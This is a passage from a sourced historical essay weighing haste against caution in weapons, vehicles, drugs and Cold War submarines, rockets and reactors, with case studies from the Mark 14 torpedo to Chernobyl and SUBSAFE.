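Over the whole war, industrial output mattered far more than fighter protection or crew training. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft and Japan about 28,000. The US Navy commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended, while Japan completed only a handful of new fleet carriers, including the Taiho. Better-protected fighters and better-trained crews would have let Japan fight on for longer, but would probably not have changed the outcome.

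### The Mark 14 torpedo

The United States had its own costly failure. American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had several separate faults:

| Fault | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Depth control | The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep and could pass under its target | August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship | It exploded too early or not at all | Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off in June 1943 |
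| Contact exploder | The firing pin often jammed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely | Autumn 1943 |
| Steering | The torpedo sometimes circled back towards the submarine | No complete remedy during the war |

The faults hid one another. While torpedoes were passing too far below their targets, nobody could tell whether the magnetic exploder worked. Once crews had corrected the depth and switched off the magnetic exploder, they found that the contact exploder failed too. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, made matters worse by blaming the crews for poor aim.

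Simple tests settled these arguments. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed how deep they had run. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Most hit, but only two exploded. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. They found that the firing pin failed most often in direct hits, which captains worked hardest to achieve, and that a lighter pin solved the problem.

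The navy had about 15 years before the war to run such tests. In 1926 it fired two live torpedoes with an early magnetic exploder at an old submarine, and one of them failed to explode. It held no realistic live trials of the finished weapon. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, so crews practised with water-filled warheads and recovered the torpedoes afterwards. These warheads were lighter than real ones, which helped to hide the depth problem. The navy also kept the magnetic exploder so secret that most crews did not train with it. The bureau was reckless even though it was not in a hurry, because it skipped an obviously valuable test to save money and keep a secret, and it gained no lead over anyone by doing so.

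Japan took more risk with its best torpedo but tested it more thoroughly. Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried the Type 93, which ran on pure oxygen. The oxygen gave it several times the range of most rivals but made it dangerous to keep on board. Its designers made it reliable by firing live torpedoes at real targets before the war. The Type 93 sank many Allied ships, but it also exploded aboard damaged Japanese cruisers, including the Mikuma at Midway and the Suzuya in 1944.

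Faults in the Mark 14 torpedo made many American attacks fail. In the first weeks of the war, American submarines made about 45 attacks around the Philippines and sank only about three ships, according to Clay Blair's *Silent Victory*. The effect over the whole campaign is harder to measure. By Blair's figures, submarines fired about eight torpedoes for each ship they sank in 1942 and about ten in 1944, after the repairs. The repairs may still have helped, because torpedoes were scarce in 1942, and captains who later had plenty could fire larger salvoes at better-defended convoys.

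American submarines sank about 180 ships in 1942 and about 600 in 1944. Working torpedoes contributed to the increase, as did more submarines, bolder captains, better radar and decoded Japanese messages. Submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. A reliable torpedo in December 1941 would have let them do more of this damage earlier and might have shortened the war, though the navy had too few submarines in 1942 to blockade Japan with any torpedo.

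## When did haste win or caution lose?

The Mark 14 torpedo failed because the US Navy would not pay for realistic tests. But in the same war, the US Army sent a bomber into combat with engines it knew were dangerous, and the bomber succeeded. The Soviet Union won with a tank full of known defects. In other cases, careful officials held back repeating rifles, motor cars and medicines, and their critics say the delay did more harm than the danger would have. The bomber, the tank and these delays make the best historical case that caution loses.

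### The B-29 bomber

The B-29 Superfortress could carry bombs much further than any earlier American bomber. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, ordered it before anyone had tested a prototype, a step that Prichard (2022), in *Part 2*, calls unconventional and risky. Its new Wright engines kept catching fire. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down a prototype in Seattle, killing everyone on board and people in the building it hit.

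Each of the B-29's main features might have taken five years to test in ordinary times, according to Air Force Magazine (2012). Engineers developed them all at once because President Roosevelt had made a promise to Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of China. The Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas* describes how factories delivered unfinished bombers to airfields, where Army mechanics tried to complete them. Arnold visited in March 1944 and was appalled. He made the B-29 the Army Air Forces' top priority, and within about a month 150 bombers had left for Asia. On 15 June they attacked a steel centre at Yawata, in Japan.

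The Army Air Forces (1945) counted the B-29s lost on combat missions by cause. The last row combines those losses with the hours flown in combat:

| Cause of loss | June–December 1944 | January–August 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Anti-aircraft fire | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Both together | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Other causes | 65 | 202 | 267 |
| All causes | 95 | 319 | 414 |
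| Losses per 1,000 combat hours | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Japanese fighters and guns accounted for only about a third of the losses. "Other causes" can include bad weather, navigation errors and empty fuel tanks as well as engine failure, so the share due to mechanical faults is uncertain. Accidents in the United States are a clearer test because they exclude combat. In 1944 the B-29 had 59 accidents per 100,000 flying hours there, compared with 25 for the older B-17. The B-29's rate fell to 34 in 1945. Its accidents in the United States killed 461 people during the war.

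Combat losses from other causes fell too, from 2.2 per 1,000 hours in 1944 to 0.5 in 1945. Mechanics had improved the engines and crews had gained experience. But General Curtis LeMay had also begun sending the bombers in at low altitude, which strained the engines less, and most missions no longer started from China. The engine was sound enough once its makers had time to work on it, and HistoryNet describes it as relatively reliable in 1950s airliners.

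The rush in Kansas achieved little. B-29s based in China depended on fuel flown in over the Himalayas, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official post-war study, judged their raids on Japan too light and inaccurate to achieve much. The bombers did most of their damage from the Mariana Islands after March 1945, when they burned Japan's cities, mined its harbours and dropped two atomic bombs. The National Museum of the USAF's *Japan Devastated* gives a loss rate of 1.9% for the firebombing campaign. The campaign killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, perhaps 100,000 of them in one night in Tokyo. Those deaths came from the B-29 working as its users intended, not from its faults, but they belong in any account of what its early arrival achieved.

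So the Army would have lost little by waiting six months in Kansas, apart from some early combat experience. Delaying the whole programme by six months would have done far more harm, because it would have pushed the main campaign past November 1945, when the Americans planned to invade Japan. The Army took a risk by ordering the B-29 before testing it, and the risk succeeded. It had also ordered a second heavy bomber, the B-32, in case the B-29 failed, but needed so few that only nine were with the Far East Air Forces in August 1945.

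### The T-34 and the Panther

The Soviet T-34 tank was not ready for war when Germany invaded in June 1941. About 980 were in the western military districts, and their first battles went very badly, partly because crews had little training and the tanks often broke down. Soviet factories then put quantity first. According to Weapons and Warfare, they simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600 between 1941 and 1943, and were building 1,300 T-34s a month by the end of that period.

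The quality of Soviet tanks suffered. Military Review's *Cracks in the armor. Defective T-34 for the front* describes a brigade that lost half of its KV heavy tanks to breakdowns on a 250-kilometre march in February 1942. Chris Intel Corner (2012) quotes American metallurgists who found a T-34's bow casting "very unsound" and saw faults in most of its welds. Chris Intel Corner (2013) adds that the T-34 the Soviets sent the Americans came from a special batch, built at the plant with the best quality at the time.

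Germany designed the Panther largely in response to the T-34 and began producing it in January 1943. The engine overheated and leaked fuel, and the transmission and final drive kept breaking. The army twice sent the early Panthers back for rebuilding. Hitler postponed his summer offensive at Kursk, partly to wait for them, and the Soviets used the delay to lay mines and dig more trenches. The Panther was still unreliable after the delay because, as Tank Archives (2014) argues, the manufacturers had put faster production ahead of fixing faults.

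The army took 200 Panthers to Kursk. Two burned out on arrival, and 184 were fit to fight when the battle began on 5 July. By the evening of 10 July, only ten were still fighting at the front. Another 25 were total losses, and 100 were waiting for repairs, 56 because of hits or mines and 44 because of mechanical faults. About 40 were on their way back from the workshops, and the repair crews had not yet dealt with the remaining 25. Soviet guns and mines therefore disabled more Panthers than mechanical defects did, though the defects were also serious.

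T-34s broke down in large numbers too. Tank Archives' *Reliability and Repairs in 2nd Tank Army* (2017) gives the records of a Soviet tank army that began its part of the Kursk campaign with 276 T-34s and recorded 71 breakdowns in 16 days, or about one for every four tanks. According to the German figures, about a quarter of the Panthers also had mechanical trouble, but after less than a week. The comparison is rough, because the Soviets could count the same tank twice and the German figure leaves out Panthers that workshops had already repaired. The T-34 was more reliable, but not by enough to explain the result on its own.

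The larger difference was in how many disabled tanks each side could recover and repair. Enemy fire knocked out 235 T-34s in those 16 days, but only 61 were beyond repair. In another Soviet tally, from Tank Archives (2014), repair bases fixed 102 of 148 lost T-34s. The T-34's simple design made it easy to repair as well as to build (FAS, *T-34 Medium Tank*). A Panther weighed about 45 tonnes and was hard to tow. From mid-July the Germans were also retreating, so they had to abandon or blow up tanks they might otherwise have repaired. By 11 August they had written off 156 Panthers.

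The Soviets also had more time and more tanks. In the spring of 1943 only about one new T-34 in ten could complete a 330-kilometre factory trial, but by early 1944 about four in five could. The Panther also improved. Wikipedia's *Panther tank* says most of its design flaws were fixed in late 1943 and early 1944, and Weapons and Warfare reports that the share fit for use rose from 37% at the end of 1943 to 54% in 1944. But Germany built only about 6,000 Panthers in the whole war, while the Soviet Union built more than 50,000 T-34s.

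Haste worked for the Soviet Union because it could replace its losses. It lost about 45,000 medium tanks during the war, most of them T-34s, and a great many of their crewmen. Better welds and gearboxes would have saved some of those men, but slower production in 1942 might have lost the war. Germany gained much less from its haste, since 200 Panthers would probably not have broken the defences at Kursk even if they had all worked perfectly.

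### Ripley and the repeating rifle

James Ripley became the Union army's chief of ordnance in April 1861, at the start of the American Civil War. Most infantrymen on both sides carried muzzle-loading muskets, which a trained soldier could fire about three times a minute. The new Spencer rifle held seven cartridges, and a soldier could fire all seven in about the time it took to reload a musket. Ripley resisted buying the Spencer, and critics have accused him ever since of prolonging the war.

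He had serious reasons. The army needed hundreds of thousands of weapons at once and already used so many types that supplying the right ammunition was difficult. In a December 1861 report, he objected that the Spencer and the similar Henry rifle were heavy and expensive, needed special cartridges and had not been through field trials. A Spencer cost about twice as much as a standard musket. Ripley was cautious in the sense used here, because he accepted less capable weapons to reduce the risk that soldiers would run out of guns or ammunition.

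Historians disagree about how much the Union was hurt by its slow adoption of breech-loaders (guns loaded from the rear, including repeaters). In *Lincoln and the Tools of War* (1956), Robert Bruce argued that if much of the Union army had carried them by the end of 1862, the war, which lasted until April 1865, would have ended at Gettysburg in July 1863 or even earlier. Edward Porter Alexander, a Confederate general, thought that breech-loaders could have ended it within a year. Carl Davis defended the Ordnance Department in *Arming the Union* (1973), stressing how hard it was to equip a huge army quickly.

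Bruce's estimate looks too high for repeaters. The government ordered 10,000 Spencers at the end of 1861 despite Ripley's objections, but the company was still setting up its factory and delivered the first rifles a year later. By mid-1863, when the Union had well over half a million men under arms, the company had made only about 7,500 for this order. An order in the summer of 1861 might have brought deliveries forward by some months, but it could not have re-equipped the army. The case against Ripley is stronger for single-shot breech-loaders such as the Sharps, which factories were already making.

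The new rifles helped the units that had them. In June 1863 a brigade of mounted infantry under John Wilder used Spencers to seize Hoover's Gap in Tennessee and hold it against repeated attacks. Wilder had arranged for his men to buy the rifles themselves. Ripley gave the lack of field trials as a reason not to buy repeaters, but he seems to have done little to organise any. Testing a few hundred Spencers in the field would have put almost no strain on the supply system and would have answered his main technical doubts. Lincoln's government replaced him in September 1863 and bought far more repeaters, most of them for the cavalry. The Union won the war, though Ripley's caution may have delayed its victory and led to more deaths.

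### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The danger was real then, because most of the vehicles were heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag but kept the walker. It did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany.

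The law discouraged some inventors. Edward Butler, who built a petrol-driven tricycle in the 1880s, wrote in 1890 that he had given up developing it because the authorities would not allow it on the roads. In 1895 magistrates fined John Henry Knight, who had built one of the first British petrol cars, after his car was driven on the road in Farnham. French firms were already selling cars to the public by then, and in 1903 French factories still built far more cars than British ones, about 30,000 compared with about 9,000.

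The gap then shrank. In 1913 Britain built about 34,000 cars to France's 45,000, and in the 1930s it overtook France. Germany had invented the petrol car and had no red flag law, yet it built fewer cars than Britain in 1913. These figures suggest that having no such law was not enough to create a large industry, and that Britain's late start did not keep it behind permanently.

There are other explanations for Britain's slow start. In *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), the economic historian S. B. Saul blamed manufacturers who cared more about engineering refinement than efficient production. Harry Lawson, a company promoter, bought up patents in the 1890s and put more effort into selling shares than building cars. A bicycle boom also absorbed capital and skilled workers until about 1897. Britain probably lost several years of experiment and some early sales because of the Acts,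 but a lasting effect is hard to find. Parliament's main error was to keep a rule for steam engines after the technology had changed.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Drug regulators can err by approving a drug that harms people or by delaying one that would have saved lives. They have a reason to fear the first mistake more, because its victims can be identified, while few of the patients who die waiting for a drug ever learn that it might have helped.

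A German company, Chemie Grünenthal, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of them born with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell it in the United States. Approval was then automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, at first because she worried about nerve damage in adults. By November 1961 doctors had linked the drug to birth defects, and the firm withdrew its application the following March.

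Investigators identified 17 affected children in the United States, where the firm had given samples to doctors. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had about 5,000. Sales on the German scale could have harmed thousands of American children, perhaps more than 10,000. Kelsey's demand for better evidence gave other people time to discover the birth defects, which she had not predicted.

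In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, with little sign that the law had kept out an unusual number of useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

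Peltzman's critics questioned both parts of this result. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug but did not cause the whole decline. There were also more ineffective drugs on the market before the law than Peltzman's figures suggested. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962, it found more than 1,000 ineffective.

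In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the phrase "drug lag" for the years that Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Britain. Beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, became the standard example, and some critics estimated that the delay caused up to 10,000 American deaths a year. But the delay also spared Americans the harm from practolol, a beta-blocker that Britain approved early and that its maker withdrew from general use in 1975, after it turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdominal tissue.

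Some of the lag came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from caution. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and it reached decisions faster without dropping the required trials. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives. Even if faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, patients lost at most about 56,000 years. By the 2000s the FDA was approving most new drugs before its European counterpart.

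A more recent assessment, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), concludes that the answer depends on the disease. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov and colleagues weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against that of rejecting a good one, and calculate that the best chance to allow for pancreatic cancer would be 24% to 28%, because the disease usually kills quickly and patients have few alternatives. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, it would be 1.2% to 1.5%, so the present standard is slightly too lax.

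### When haste is worth the risk

Haste succeeded when the force as a whole could survive the failures. Faults in the B-29 and the T-34 killed crews, but they struck one machine at a time, and the rest of the force could still fight. Mechanics could repair many of the damaged machines and modify the others. Britain's all-tank formations and unsafe ammunition handling, by contrast, failed during battles, when commanders had little chance to correct them.

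Quick feedback mattered as much. An engine fire or a broken gearbox is obvious within hours, and an engineer can usually find the cause. Thalidomide harmed children months before anyone could see the damage, and doctors took four years to identify the drug as the cause. Faster sales would have harmed more children before doctors learned enough to protect them.

For haste to win, delay must also cause a loss that cannot be made up later. Soviet factories could not make up in 1944 for tanks the army lacked in 1942, and a patient with pancreatic cancer cannot wait five years for a trial. British carmakers lost early sales, and Google is said to have lost some by holding back its chatbot, but most of their market was still to come.

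Even where all of this holds, it justifies skipping only the precautions that take up scarce time. A field trial of the Spencer could have run while factories kept making muskets, and the FDA shortened the wait for new drugs by adding reviewers, without dropping any tests.

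## Whose submarines, rockets and reactors failed worse in the Cold War?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear submarines, long-range rockets and large reactors, often within a few years of each other. Few other rivals can be compared so closely. The Americans took more precautions for most of the period, but they adopted several of the best ones only after people had died.

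### The loss of the Thresher

The USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. About 3,000 of its brazed pipe joints were exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that more than 400 joints might therefore have been faulty. Going to sea without checking the rest was reckless by the definition used here, because the test had just found substandard joints.

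The navy believes a joint burst and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes. *H-019-3* (Cox 2018), the navy's own list of submarine accidents, notes that acoustics experts doubt that a joint burst. A leak at that depth should have been loud enough to show up in recordings of the sinking.

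Within two months the navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each of these, suppliers and shipyards must keep records of the materials, welds and tests, signed by the people who did the work. If a record is missing, the navy does not certify the work, however good it was. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repairs must document the work in the same way. Separate offices set the technical rules, manage the schedule and audit the results, so a manager who is running late cannot simply waive a requirement.

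SUBSAFE slowed both construction and overhauls. The Thresher had entered service 13 months after launch. The Greenling, a sister ship launched in April 1964, took 43 months, though some of that went into lengthening its hull. An overhaul that used to take nine months could take three years with the full safety work. The navy did not want so many submarines out of service for so long, and in 1967 it gave the USS Scorpion a shorter overhaul and put off part of the safety work. The Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, but nobody can be sure because, according to Cox, investigators never settled on a cause.

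Sullivan compares the 16 submarines the navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963 with the one it has lost since. This comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was. By Cox's accounts, seven of the 16 sank after collisions, one ran aground and one caught fire, and SUBSAFE does little to prevent such accidents. The other seven flooded or disappeared for unknown reasons, six of them before 1945.

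Still, no certified submarine has sunk. In 2005 the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but managed to reach the surface. The programme's scope is too narrow to cover fire, however, and the navy scrapped the USS Miami after a shipyard worker set it alight in 2012.

### The Soviet submarine fleet

Soviet submarines had far more accidents, but this is not apparent from the number of sinkings. The first row of the table comes from the U.S. Naval Institute, and the last two come from *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996), which combines the American record with those of Britain and France. Ølgaard, a Danish nuclear engineer, calls an accident severe if it sank the ship, killed more than five people, or forced the navy to replace the reactors or retire the vessel.

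| | Soviet Union | United States or West |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines built, 1945–91 | 235 | 169 (US) |
| Sunk by accident and not recovered, to 1991 | 3 | 2 (US) |
| Deaths in those sinkings | about 100 | 228 (US) |
| Severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, to 1994 | 2.6 | 0.7 (West) |
| Reactor accidents, to 1994 | 16 | 0 (West) |

The American and Soviet navies each lost a little over 1% of the nuclear submarines they built, and the American sinkings killed more people. But both American losses came before 1969, while the Soviet navy lost submarines in 1970, 1986 and 1989, and a fourth in 1983 that it raised. A fire aboard the Soviet submarine K-3, which survived, also killed 39 men in 1967. Arctic Portal's *Energy Portlet* lists two more sinkings under the Russian flag, including that of the Kursk, which killed 118 men in 2000.

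Ølgaard's rate of severe accidents per reactor-year is three to four times as high for the Soviet fleet as for Western fleets. The gap per ship was wider because most Soviet submarines had two reactors. At the Soviet rate, Western navies would have had eight or nine reactor accidents. Ølgaard suspects that the US Navy was better at avoiding publicity, but it would have been difficult to hide that many. On land, an accident at a small experimental US Army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961.

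Haste may have contributed to the best-known Soviet case. In July 1961 a leak developed in the cooling system of K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. According to some of Ølgaard's sources, the builders had left out an emergency cooling system to avoid delaying the submarine. According to another, it had one that did not work. The crew improvised a replacement from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness.

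*Health Effects of Onboard Radiation Accidents in the Soviet Nuclear Submarines* (Ilyin, Kochetkov and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account, in which a gauge wrongly showed that the reactor had lost all its pressure, and the men themselves released radioactive steam when they opened the pipework to fit the new system. If that is right, a second gauge might have saved them.

Other accidents happened in dock, during refuelling. In 1965 workers lifted the lid of K-11's reactor too far and pulled the control rods out with it, with no neutron detectors running to warn them. In 1985 an uncontrolled chain reaction blew up K-431's reactor, killing ten men and exposing 290 to high levels of radiation. Neither a height limit on the crane nor a working detector would have slowed Soviet submarine building much.

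The Soviet navy gained some performance by taking risks. It built the world's fastest submarines and its deepest-diving combat submarine. The fast Alfa class used liquid-metal-cooled reactors, which were small and powerful, but the metal could solidify in the pipes. Reactors of this type account for four of the nine cooling failures that Ølgaard counts. The Alfas were also noisy at speed. American submarines remained quieter for most of the Cold War. Quietness usually mattered more than speed because a submarine that hears its opponent first can choose whether to fight.

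### The race into space

In October 1960, when many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, Soviet engineers were struggling to launch their new R-16 intercontinental missile. *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space programme, describes what happened. A propellant leak delayed the launch by a day, and the commission in charge had the missile repaired while it was still full of fuel. About 200 people were near the pad half an hour before the new launch time, when the second stage ignited by mistake and set off the first. The explosion killed 126 people, though other counts range from 92 to 165. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had scoffed at suggestions that he leave the area.

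The next R-16 did not fly until February 1961. The explosion also disrupted plans to put a man in orbit in December, because many of the same organisations worked on both rockets. This disruption and other technical failures pushed the flight back to April. Yuri Gagarin still reached space before the first American, but only by 23 days.

American contractors took a similar risk in August 1965, when they worked in a missile silo near Searcy, Arkansas, without first draining the Titan II missile inside. Hydraulic fluid caught fire and 53 workers died, though the missile did not explode.

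The Soviet moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and nobody ever fired the complete stage on the ground. In *Rockets and People*, Chertok recalls a conversation about this with Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, in the winter of 1964–65. One of Korolev's deputies wanted a test stand for the whole stage. It would have cost about a hundred million roubles and taken three to four years to build, so tests could not have begun before 1968. Korolev was already short of money and went without the stand.

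The first N1 took off on 21 February 1969 and crashed after about a minute, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*. By the estimate Korolev rejected, the test stand could have been running by then, so skipping it saved money more than time. Three more N1s failed between July 1969 and November 1972, all during the first stage's flight, and one of them destroyed its launch pad. Bricks in Space, a spaceflight blog, argues that ground firings would have revealed the engine cluster's problems earlier.

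A test stand might well have given the Soviet Union a working moon rocket in the early 1970s, instead of four failed launches and a cancelled programme. It probably would not have put a Soviet cosmonaut on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union started late. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* dates its decision to join the race to August 1964, three years after the American one. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, also describes shortages, managerial gridlock and a feud between Korolev and the leading engine designer.

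NASA also took risks with its Saturn V moon rocket. Its engineers had planned to test the rocket one live stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In late 1963 George Mueller, who ran crewed spaceflight, told them to fly all three live stages together on the first launch. The launch succeeded in November 1967, and the decision removed the need for several test flights. NASA had reduced the risk by first firing the engines on the ground singly, in clusters and as complete stages. The N1 also carried live upper stages on its first flight, but without that preparation. NASA put astronauts on the third Saturn V even though two engines had shut down early on the second. No Saturn V was destroyed in 13 launches.

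Apollo's worst accident happened in a rehearsal on 27 January 1967, when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft on its launch pad and killed three astronauts. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the rising pressure. Engineers knew about earlier oxygen fires, and an executive at a contractor had warned NASA of the danger months before. But NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. This was reckless. American astronauts did not fly again until October 1968, but the delay did less harm than it might have, because the Saturn V was not ready for most of 1967 and engineers used the time to rebuild the spacecraft.

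The Soviet Union did not benefit from the pause. In April 1967 it launched Soyuz 1 despite many known defects and earlier uncrewed test flights that had gone badly. The parachutes failed, and Vladimir Komarov, the only cosmonaut on board, died. No Soviet crew flew for the next 18 months.

### Reactors with and without a last barrier

The first of the three big reactor accidents happened in Britain, an American ally. Britain had hurriedly built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its bombs. Fans cooled them by blowing air through their cores and up tall chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters when the chimneys were already going up, so the builders had to put the filters at the top, at great expense. People on the project called them "Cockcroft's Folly". In October 1957 one reactor caught fire. The filters stopped much of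 the radioactive dust but were less effective against iodine vapour.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and engineers had written warnings about it, but these had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Though the American industry had been careless about passing on warnings, it had taken care to put the reactor inside a thick containment building, which kept in nearly all the dangerous material. Filters and containment can limit the damage even from a fault that nobody foresaw.

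The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no such building around the core. Ølgaard calls the design inherently unstable. If the cooling water boiled, the nuclear reaction could speed up, whereas in most Western reactors it slows down. The control rods had graphite tips that could briefly increase the power as the rods entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983 but had not corrected it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it could be. On 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, the operators pressed the shutdown button. The rods went in, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The graphite in its core then burned for days.

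The table gives estimates of the radioactive iodine released, in terabecquerels (TBq), and of the deaths:

| Accident | Iodine-131 released | Deaths within months | Later cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | 700–1,800 TBq | none | about 100 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | under 1 TBq | none | about one, or none |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 1,800,000 TBq | about 30 | 4,000–60,000 |

Scientists can't distinguish most of the later deaths from the much larger number of ordinary cancers, so they calculate them from the doses people received. The low figure for Chernobyl comes from a 2005 report by United Nations agencies and covers only the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The highest estimates also include tiny risks to hundreds of millions of others, assuming that no dose is harmless. Some researchers think the official figures for Three Mile Island are also too low, but no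 plausible correction would bring them close to those for Chernobyl.

Full containment would have made the huge RBMK reactors much more expensive. But warning operators about the control rods would have cost almost nothing, and the Soviet Union did modify the rods in its other RBMKs after the Chernobyl accident.

### American bombs and the limits of care

The Americans took much greater risks with nuclear weapons. For much of the 1960s the US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion.

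In January 1966 another bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later a bomber crashed near Thule, in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs went off. The Air Force ended the armed flights only after this second crash. Engineers had designed the bombs so that an accidental blast would not start a nuclear explosion, and this precaution worked both times. *Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* counts at least three dozen serious accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950.

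The political scientist Scott Sagan used American cases of this kind to test two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The first is that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, trains constantly, installs backups and learns from its mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways, too quickly for people to intervene. Sagan expected the record of American nuclear forces to fit the first theory, but found that the second explained it better.

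Safeguards caused some of the near misses Sagan describes. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to watch the base's early-warning radar and report if the Soviets destroyed it. If it had hit the radar instead, American commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. A wiring mistake triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

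Sagan also argues that organisations learn less from near misses than they should, because the people involved want to avoid blame. SUBSAFE's history partly supports this. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that years without a loss had made people complacent, and that they had started treating strict requirements as goals. But the navy found the problem through its own audits and tightened the programme. Its task was easier than the Air Force's, since a shipyard can keep a submarine in dock until the paperwork is complete, while bombers on alert had to be ready within minutes. Sagan also had no comparable Soviet records, so his book is stronger evidence that careful organisations can come close to disaster than that they come as close to it as careless ones do.

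### What secrecy hid

The United States published an official list of its nuclear weapon accidents, while the Soviet Union hid its own. Until 1989, Soviet officials said that Nedelin had died in an air crash. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, they blamed tainted meat. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reports that records of submarine accidents from 1961 to 1985 were still secret twelve years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

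The counts have therefore kept changing. Ilyin and colleagues count eight serious reactor accidents on Soviet submarines, with 25 deaths and about 1,000 people exposed to radiation above the legal limits. An earlier medical register listed only five accidents and 12 deaths. Ilyin and colleagues attribute four deaths to K-27's reactor accident in 1968, while Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* gives nine. The counts also depend on definitions. The Outrider Foundation (2019) catalogued about 500 accidents on 226 nuclear submarines from six countries, far more than Ølgaard's 61 events.

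The bias may also favour the Western side. Ølgaard thought that by 1996 outsiders knew more about Soviet submarine accidents than about Western ones, so more Western accidents might be missing from the record. Counting them could narrow the gap in minor accidents, but probably not in sinkings or melted reactors.

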